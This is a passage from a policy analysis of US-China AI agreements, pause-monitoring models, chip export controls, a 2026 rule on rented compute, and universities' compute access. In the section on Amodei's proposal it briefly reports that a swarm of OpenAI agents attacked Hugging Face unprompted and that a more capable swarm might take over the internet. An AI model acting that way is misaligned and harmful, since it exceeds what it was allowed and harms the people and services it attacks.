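If inspections would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and the response window is w months, the probability of at least one finding within the window is p = 1 − e^(−mw). This probability reaches 32% when m = 0.383/w. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring to reach the same probability.

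The cost of monitoring also limits how much of it the countries will accept. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither will therefore support more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That rate is enough to deter cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months, and the window falls below this length after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

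| Assumption changed from the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but nothing to copy | Never |

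Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and a country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended on schedule.

The dates depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. The payoffs imply milder risks than the rest of the scenario does. If Gan uses the scenario's own risks, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, and the follower would know it. If an unrestrained takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement lasts only to month 0.1.

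The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would pass the follower after restarting and still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

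Deterrence is also a modest standard, because a government that cheated despite a 32% chance of being caught in time would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for in the main example. Gan also counts only the money and effort that inspections require, not the risk that inspectors will see things a government wants to keep secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that its proposed treaty would give up the American lead. It recommends the treaty anyway because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

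The direction of the effect is better supported than the dates. The window shrinks during the pause in every variant Gan tries that starts with one. But it shrinks because compute keeps growing, so if an agreement also held total compute constant, the catch-up time in this model would stay at 12 months. This is another reason to limit chip production along with training.

### Plan A and Amodei's proposal

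Gan presents the model as a test for Plan A, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race that would otherwise produce superintelligence in 2030. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and open their research to scrutiny. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that frees each country from worrying that the other is cutting corners and racing ahead.

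A five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The comparison is loose, because Gan's countries stop when AI can automate software engineering, while Plan A's countries stop at the top of the same scale. Plan A's countries would also have had six years by then to make inspections cheaper and more reliable. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

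Plan A's threat to destroy data centres would apply to the chips each side has built since the deal began, so it addresses the growing stock of compute. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions kill switches that the rival controls. Another option is to build data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If this worked, a cheater could not use the new chips and the response window would stop shrinking. Plan A therefore depends on whether governments would carry out the threat, and Forethought doubts that they would.

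In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development without pausing it. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have learned little from the weak models of the time. Researchers can learn far more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

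Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

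In Gan's model, a leader could gain one or two years alone, but only with large sacrifices. If it put 0.85% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, it could stretch its 18 months of development to 47 before the follower caught up. The global risk would still be 67%, nearly all of it from the follower. Amodei's second and third steps are therefore not interchangeable. Coordination among democracies can keep American companies from racing each other, but it does little about the danger from a country outside the group.

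### Chips as bargaining leverage

If an agreement with China is worth much more than a slowdown without one, it matters whether control over chips helps to get it. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He would support a slowdown only if it did not let Beijing overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, expect a longer American lead to bring more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Chips could also be offered as a reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI to import advanced chips.

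A chip advantage can also lengthen the response window. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as hardware restrictions might, raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion, through better protection of algorithms, raises it to 14.9. Security against copying looks more valuable here partly because Gan's follower does so little research of its own, and chips would matter more against a follower that did more.

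But the advantage can also make an agreement less attractive to the weaker side. In Gan's main example, each country gets half of the strategic control, whether they cooperate or race. If the leader gets 55% instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so cooperation can be sustained only until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60%, it can be sustained only until month 2.9. Gan does not link this effect to the longer catch-up time, so we can't tell from the model whether a bigger lead makes an agreement last longer. An agreement might avoid the problem by promising the follower more than it could expect from a race.

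Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers reportedly move them to China through other countries, and developers such as DeepSeek get more from the hardware they have. Countries also benefit from adopting AI across their economies, which does not always require the largest models or the best chips. Chatham House recommends combining chip controls with compute thresholds, limits on what users can run, and checks on who rents computing power.

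Most of this is evidence that controls will not stop Chinese AI, but they could still be useful in a negotiation. Leverage requires only that China would give something up to get more chips, and a thriving black market suggests that it wants them. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but its argument implies that the leverage is temporary, since each gain in efficiency makes the missing chips less important.

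Inconsistent US policy may be the bigger weakness. Chatham House points out that the Trump administration dropped one export rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress pushed for tighter controls. China has little reason to make lasting concessions for access that Washington could withdraw a year later.

Another view is that controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. Chen reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial treated his safety argument as cover for holding back Chinese AI and excluding China from global governance. This supports the worry that a call for joint restraint loses credibility when it comes with demands for tighter controls. But a newspaper editorial does not establish the Chinese government's negotiating position, and the White House took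 steps towards an AI incident hotline with China in the same month, with export controls in force. A hotline requires neither government to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence that they could agree on a pause under the same conditions.

The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. That would test how much the controls obstruct cooperation before either country had to limit its own AI.

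The two uses of a chip advantage also conflict. If the United States trades chips for an agreement, China's own research speeds up and the response window shrinks. In Gan's variant where the follower copies less and its own research is about twice as strong, cooperation is supportable only until month 8.0. A government that plans to sell access therefore needs cheaper monitoring or a limit on total compute as part of the same deal. A government that prefers to keep its controls during a pause has to offer China something else, such as shared safety research, which reduces the danger for both countries without speeding up a secret programme.

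## When chip export controls help and when they backfire

Export controls quickly cut a rival's supply of chips. But they also leave the rival's chipmakers with captive customers and give its government a reason to subsidise them, so domestic chips may eventually supply more compute than the controls took away. Whether the controls help or backfire depends on how fast the rival can build its own chip industry and whether decisive AI capabilities arrive first.

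In this invented example, a rival's compute would double every year without controls. Controls immediately cut its compute to 40% of what it would otherwise have been, and growth after that depends on how the rival's chip industry responds. The table shows the rival's compute under controls as a share of its compute without them.

| Response of the rival's chip industry | Growth per year | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
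|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls set off a strong push for domestic chips | 2.4x | 58% | 100% | 248% |
| The rival was already building most of that industry | 2.1x | 44% | 51% | 65% |
| Controls on chipmaking tools also slow its factories | 1.9x | 36% | 31% | 24% |

If export controls prompt the rival to push hard for domestic chips, they help for five years and then backfire. If the rival was going to build its own chip industry anyway, the controls help for almost 19 years.

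### When decisive AI arrives

Much of the dispute over controls comes from different forecasts about AI. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, collects the main positions. Amodei thought extremely powerful AI could emerge by 2026 or 2027 and wanted strong controls to keep democracies ahead when it did. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks such dates are a few years too early. He points out that controls also limit how much AI China can run, even if Chinese companies copy the models.

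The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that chip controls work in the long run. If the important advances take ten years or more, China will probably have capable chip factories by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies sales. Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and tighten those on chipmaking equipment. This would give up the immediate cut in China's compute in exchange for a weaker Chinese chip industry later.

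Thompson also worries that export controls give China less reason to avoid a war over Taiwan. As long as Chinese companies buy their best chips from TSMC, a war that destroyed its factories would hurt China as well as the United States. Controls reduce China's loss but not America's, although China would still lose the older types of chip that Taiwan makes for cars and appliances. ICLE calls Taiwan's vulnerability perhaps the most critical consideration, but it is hard to weigh because nobody knows how much the fear of losing chips restrains Beijing.

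In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* applied the argument about timing to President Trump's decision to license some advanced chips for China. It argued that scaling had stopped producing major improvements and that Chinese companies were matching American coding models with domestic chips. It concluded that strict controls would shut US suppliers out of the high end of the world's biggest chip market for little benefit.

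The claim of a plateau now looks wrong. AISI measured jumps in cyber capability two months later, and Amodei describes faster progress since the summer. But the argument was conditional. Faster progress makes it more likely that decisive AI will arrive before China can supply itself with chips, though the date is still uncertain.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas expects nearly the opposite timing, with China coping with the controls at first and struggling later. He estimated that at the end of 2025 China would have about 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million, most of them faster than China's. But the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, or about 2% of China's total. By concentrating its chips, China could let at least one company match such a run despite the national shortage.

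Harithas expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. If the number rises from 100,000 to three million in five years, it nearly doubles each year. A country whose chip stock grows more slowly must use a growing share of it for one model, and eventually its smuggled, modified and domestic chips will not be enough.

Harithas and Thompson disagree about whether Chinese chip production can catch up with demand for compute. Harithas and Lambert disagree about whether AI's decisive advantage comes from having one very capable model or from running millions of copies for research, business or military work. China's total chip supply matters from the start if the advantage requires millions of copies, but it matters little for now if one model is enough, because China can pool its chips.

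### How long each control takes to work

Export controls on finished chips affect AI systems fairly quickly. A company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. If it can't get chips today, it will have fewer for developing the models it releases one to two and a half years from now. A shortage affects services that run existing models sooner.

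Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to have an effect than controls on chips. China has been unable to buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines since 2019, and by about 2023 their absence was clearly limiting SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. A new tool control would affect AI systems only after the next generation of factories is built and developers train models on the chips, so one that began in 2027 might not affect them until the early 2030s. Controls on components fall in between. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and to more chipmaking tools (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

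These delays underlie the objection that chip policy comes too late or matters too little. If decisive AI arrives before about 2028, chip factories planned today will open too late to affect it. If AI instead raises growth gradually over decades, the technology will spread, and the countries that use it most will gain the most, whoever makes the chips. On this view, a ban works like a heavy tax because it raises the price of chips but can't keep them from buyers who will pay.

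The objection fails to distinguish chips from chip factories, and it ignores the intervening years. If decisive AI arrives between 2028 and 2035, controls on chips have time to work. If it arrives late in that period, new controls on chipmaking tools do too. China also can't simply make up the shortage by buying from other suppliers, as it might with oil, because few firms make the best chips and the tools for them. Even if two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI agents.

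Renting chips abroad only partly substitutes for owning them, because Chinese privacy law restricts some uses of foreign data centres, and another government can cut off the service or seize the machines in a conflict. For finished chips, these points are a good reply to the objection. They are a weaker reply for new controls on chipmaking tools, which are of little use to anyone who expects decisive AI by 2030. They also don't settle whether hostility over chips would damage the cooperation that a government might need most if AI advances very fast.

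### What the United States did from 2022 to early 2026

The first broad controls, in October 2022, aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. The limits depended partly on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia designed versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, for the Chinese market. CSIS puts the number of these chips at 790,000. According to ICLE, DeepSeek partly made up for the slower links by assigning 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to manage communication between chips.

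In October 2023 the government changed the technical limits to cover such chips. It also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that met the new limits, and CSIS projected that Chinese buyers would purchase 1.9 million of them over 2024 and 2025.

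Chinese companies also turned to renting, because they could not lawfully buy the best chips but it appeared they could pay for time on chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve customers in China.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with terms that depended on the destination. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*), but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad stayed in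 force, but exporters were unsure enough about this that BIS had to confirm it a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

In January 2026 the US government loosened the controls on sales to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials decide case by case on licences for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, which they had normally refused. Exporters must certify that China will receive at most half as many units of a product as US customers, and that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. Officials still normally refuse licences for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Brookings reports that the government also takes 25%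 of the sale price, and that no chips had shipped by late February.

These changes make the four years a poor test of steady controls. After each rule, Chinese companies found another legal source of compute, so they lost less access than the rules alone would imply. China still had a strong reason to build its own industry, because it could not count on future access. A chip factory runs for many years, so a government deciding whether to fund one cares more about what it will be able to buy over that time than about this year's licences.

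So loosening controls now may return compute to China without removing much of its motive for independence. Brookings notes that Beijing attached its own conditions to H200 imports to protect its push for self-reliance. American sales could still slow Chinese chipmakers, since a company that buys an H200 may not buy a Huawei chip. But this benefit is smaller than keeping China dependent, as critics of the 2022 controls had hoped to do.

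### The rule on rented compute

The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies when a supplier knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies more compute than the threshold, roughly 750 H100s. The threshold applies to linked sites combined, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after its chips arrive. Data centres that already serve them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

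The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies if the exporter reports the shipments. It leaves foundries and chip packagers fewer ways to certify on their own that a customer's design needs no licence, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Suppliers have to find out who uses the computers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use. The restriction also covers a customer from a third country if it is training models for a Chinese company.

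BIS claims that some of this was already illegal. It now reads the 2023 requirement as covering any data centre where a Chinese company was the exclusive or main remote user, and it tells companies that broke that requirement to report themselves. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. A data centre operator could use both facts to challenge the rule in court.

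The government had not announced any amendment by early December. On 3 December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the rule in its November form. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm advises companies to raise points including the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

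### How much the rule could delay China

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute by renting abroad. Its April estimate, made before it built a new model of Chinese compute, was more than a third. Rented chips are in larger clusters than domestic ones, so they make up about a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates this rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power), about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. It calls these figures illustrative.

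ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of compute delay. If China reaches a given level of compute in June instead of March, the delay is three months. The model counts chips installed in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented chips. In the model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay in China's frontier compute by the end of 2028.

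A rough check gives a similar result. A country that loses a third of its compute is set back by however long the rest takes to grow by half, which is seven months if compute doubles every year. ChinaTalk's ratio implies a delay of more than ten months if the rule stopped all renting, which could reflect slower growth in China's supply or a rising share of rented chips. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected China's largest cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029.

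The biggest unknown is how much renting the rule will stop, and this uncertainty accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. The amount stopped depends on how much of the rented compute the rule covers, how many licences officials grant, and how much compute leaks through intermediaries. In ChinaTalk's view, the rule covers nearly all the visible rented frontier compute.

Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, officials refuse applications for 80% of the compute it covers, and 30% of what they refuse reaches Chinese users anyway. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 53%, of rented compute, which causes a delay of five to six months. If officials refuse only 50%, and half of what they refuse still reaches Chinese users, the rule stops 24% and the delay is about two and a half months.

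The delay could be much shorter because the rule does not require a licence for compute that data centres use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The same chips can recommend videos and train language models, so officials would have to check that the chips are used only to recommend videos.

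ChinaTalk expects China's gap with the US to be narrower in capability than in compute, because Chinese companies can learn from American models' answers or steal their weights. In Gan's model, losing a third of its compute would slow the follower's own research by only 18%, and even a 25% slowdown delayed its catch-up by a month and a half. But copied models still need chips to run on, and the rule's threshold is low enough to cover large services as well as training.

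### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

SMIC was making chips with 7-nanometre technology by July 2022, before the first broad controls began. It had no extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it used older deep-ultraviolet machines and built up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures, which takes longer and spoils more chips. This early start supports the view that China was seeking independence anyway.

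The controls seem to have affected how many such chips China could make more than whether it could make them at all. ICLE cites an estimate that SMIC's output at this level was in the low tens of thousands of wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month, against the hundreds of thousands it had planned. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times carried in November 2026, Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip this year, far short of demand. By ChinaTalk's figures, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, about 50% more than Huawei's planned output. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

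Hindustan Times reports that China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. China may be able to reduce the harm from controls sooner than that, because developers can use a larger number of slower chips. Huawei does this by linking hundreds of thousands of them into clusters. But one of its largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

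DeepSeek's next model, V5, may be the best test so far of whether Chinese chips can train frontier models. People familiar with the company told the *Journal* that DeepSeek has been training it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Alibaba's chief executive has said that his company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. If these models do well, Chinese developers will have less reason to think they need Nvidia, but that would not prove that China can make enough of these chips to supply them all.

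Claims about which chips a company used also need checking. Brookings relied on Zhipu's claim that it built GLM-5 entirely with domestic chips. ChinaTalk reports that a newer analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, finds signs that four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese companies could get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, some of the evidence that China can manage without American chips instead shows how well its companies got around the controls.

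Chinese AI companies seem to be short of compute. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read to free up compute for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an update. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the *Journal* that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research in the past year. Most of this happened before the November rule could have had an effect, and fast-growing demand would also cause shortages. But earlier controls had limited how quickly these companies could add chips.

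The November rule may speed up the move to domestic chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect Chinese laboratories to rely more on these chips. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia, quoted by The Straits Times, predicts that the shift will become irreversible once domestic hardware and software work well together. Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China, another research firm, agrees that tighter access could bring forward China's timetable, but expects progress to take a while. The timing matters for the trade-off because the loss of rented compute begins within months, while any extra factories take years.

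The restrictions on foundries directly limit one form of substitution, in which Chinese companies design their own chips and have TSMC or Samsung make them. Both manufacturers have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to press reports that ChinaTalk cites. If officials refuse licences for these designs, Chinese companies will depend more on SMIC's limited output. But if officials are only slow to process applications, they will delay phone chips that pose little risk.

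Harithas warns against assuming that China will follow the same path as ASML and TSMC. Huawei is reportedly testing an extreme-ultraviolet machine similar to ASML's, while other projects involve finding a different light source or chip materials other than silicon. China could also invest in algorithms that need less compute. Any of these could fail, but if one succeeds, China has reason to hide it until it can produce at scale, and Harithas thinks the United States might find out one or two years late. A government that plans to adjust its controls to China's progress has to allow for that delay.

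### Smuggling and enforcement

Smuggling reduces the effect of controls on both finished chips and rented compute. The US government is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The *Journal*'s sources say that Megaspeed arranged for billions of dollars' worth to go to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips were also found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

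Even so, controls can work without stopping every shipment. If smuggling doubles the price of a chip, a given budget buys half as many. Smugglers also have trouble supplying tens of thousands of matching chips to one site, along with the networking equipment and repairs that a training cluster needs. Industry insiders told the *Journal* that China has built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but that these fall far short of its training needs.

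Rented compute should be easier to police than smuggled chips because the data centres are large and few. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants, and three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the compute at those sites. The owners also want to keep buying American chips, so they have a reason to comply if breaking the rules could cut off their supply. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that complying could be as simple as collecting basic information about customers.

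Chinese companies are already looking for ways around the rule. Some are exploring data centres in Europe and the United States, where they would rent through local firms without obvious ties to China. ChinaTalk reads the rule as not covering data centres inside the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify this. Finding enough capacity for a large training run this way would be difficult, and riskier than the old arrangements in Southeast Asia.

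Much therefore depends on whether officials want to enforce the rule. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed that it be issued. But BIS still decides on the licences, and ChinaTalk doubts its commitment. The rule gives no factors for deciding applications, so officials could approve most of them without changing the regulations. Lenient licensing could have the drawbacks of both strict controls and no controls, because China would keep much of its compute, and fear of a cut-off would still drive investment in its own chips.

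Controls on chipmaking tools also need allies' support. The Dutch toolmaker ASML made 29% of its sales in China in 2023, according to ICLE, and the Dutch government at first disagreed with Washington about where to set the limits. Toolmakers may lose less than they fear. SemiAnalysis found that buyers elsewhere made up for the lost sales within a few quarters, and that American toolmakers' first 24 months under the controls were among their best.

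### Matching controls to expectations

A government can combine controls on chips and tools in four ways. The effects below assume that the government enforces its controls reasonably well and that its allies do the same with controls on tools.

| Policy | China's compute in the next few years | China's chip industry | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips, rented compute and tools | Lower | Strong demand, slow production | Decisive AI could arrive soon, or the date is very uncertain |
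| Sell chips, restrict tools | Higher | Weaker demand, slow production | Decisive AI is at least ten years away |
| Restrict chips, sell tools | Lower | Strong demand, faster production | Decisive AI is only a few years away |
| Sell both | Higher | Weaker demand, faster production | Sales matter more than keeping a lead in AI |

The main alternative to restricting both chips and chipmaking tools is to sell the chips and restrict only the tools, as Thompson recommends. This works best if Chinese companies would respond by buying fewer domestic chips. The more committed Beijing is to self-reliance, the less the United States gains from the sales. If AI advances quickly, China will also have the extra compute from those chips during the most important years.

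Restricting chips while selling chipmaking tools is hard to defend unless decisive AI is very close, because China would lose compute now but gain the means to replace it. This combination is the worst row in the first table, and weak enforcement by allies could produce it by accident.

The delays also affect which decisions should come first. A government can change its chip licensing policy every year and see results in AI systems within one to two and a half years, though it cannot recall chips already sold. Controls on chipmaking tools have to begin now to matter in the early 2030s. Someone unsure when decisive AI will arrive therefore has more reason to settle tool policy early, and to review chip sales as evidence comes in from DeepSeek's V5, Huawei's output and the first licences under the November rule.

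## Effects on researchers' access to compute

Compute policies that target leading companies or rival states can also affect researchers at universities and independent safety groups. Most rules for frontier developers don't apply to these researchers because they have so little compute. But a rule with much lower compute limits, or one that makes chips scarcer, could stop much of their work.

### How little compute universities have

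*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) named the gap between large technology firms and less prestigious universities the "compute divide". It studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large firms and the 50 top-ranked universities had increased their participation since deep learning took off in 2012.

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, looked at who builds large models. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories built about 65% of the notable models that ranked in the top quarter of their time for training compute. By the early 2020s their share was about 10%. In 2024 industry produced nearly 90% of all notable models, and Epoch AI counted none from academia, according to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

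The gap in computing capacity between universities and industry is probably still widening. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts annual growth in capacity at about 18% in universities, 43% in national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry's capacity to universities' grows by about half each year and nearly eightfold in five years.

A typical academic can use about four GPUs for a few days at a time, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for renting cloud compute, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. The sample is small and was recruited partly through Twitter, so it may overrepresent people who were unhappy with their hardware. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing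 Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. The mean was 46, because a few projects used enormous clusters.

Some universities have bought hundreds of H100 GPUs. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* lists 300 for Princeton, 384 for Harvard and 600 for the University of Texas at Austin. Meta announced an order for 350,000 in the same week as Princeton's.

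Researchers might need talent more than they need chips. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues) reports a survey of more than 400 US AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's summary, more of them named talent than compute as what limited their choice of projects, and academic and industry researchers had similar concerns about compute. One possible explanation is that people choose projects that fit their hardware and then don't feel short of it. Most of the academics in Khandelwal's survey said they wanted to run more expensive experiments and would do so if they had the chips.

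More compute also does not guarantee influential work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws this conclusion from papers at leading language-processing conferences. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited papers, but those institutions also have better-known researchers and larger networks.

### What outside researchers contribute

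Governments that regulate AI companies need someone who can check the companies' claims. Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that companies have enough reason to examine their own models, since customers understand the risks poorly and releasing a product first can be more profitable than being careful. Academics can also publish unwelcome findings more safely than company employees can. A Google employee who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models reportedly lost their job over it.

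Academic teams are also more open with their code than industry teams. In a sample of 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, 81% of all-academic teams had released their code. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower.

A shortage of compute affects some kinds of checking more than others. Testing a finished model requires only inference, and academics have done a lot of this with models that companies publish. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its variants more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Finding out why a model behaves as it does can require training several versions that differ in one respect, which takes far more compute.

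When few researchers can afford controlled experiments, a field can take years to correct a mistaken explanation of why a model works, as happened with OpenAI's image model CLIP. The field at first credited CLIP's success to its training objective. About three years after CLIP, controlled experiments showed that the objective contributed less than researchers had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that in the meantime the field settled on one approach too early.

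They also show that academics can do more than many assume. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With more efficient software and newer chips, four A100s (the H100's predecessor) could repeat the run in 18 days.

### Which rules reach a university

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 30 days. The table compares this with other hardware that academics use, generously assuming that a single project has all of it. The last row shows a shared machine for Swiss universities, which has 10,000 H100s according to Khandelwal and colleagues.

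| Hardware | FLOP in 30 days | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s | 1.3 × 10^21 | 8 months | 64 years | 640 years |
| 16 H100s | 1.6 × 10^22 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| Princeton's 300 H100s | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 day | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| Texas's 600 H100s | 6.2 × 10^23 | 12 hours | 7 weeks | 1.3 years |
| Swiss universities' 10,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10^25 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 1 month |

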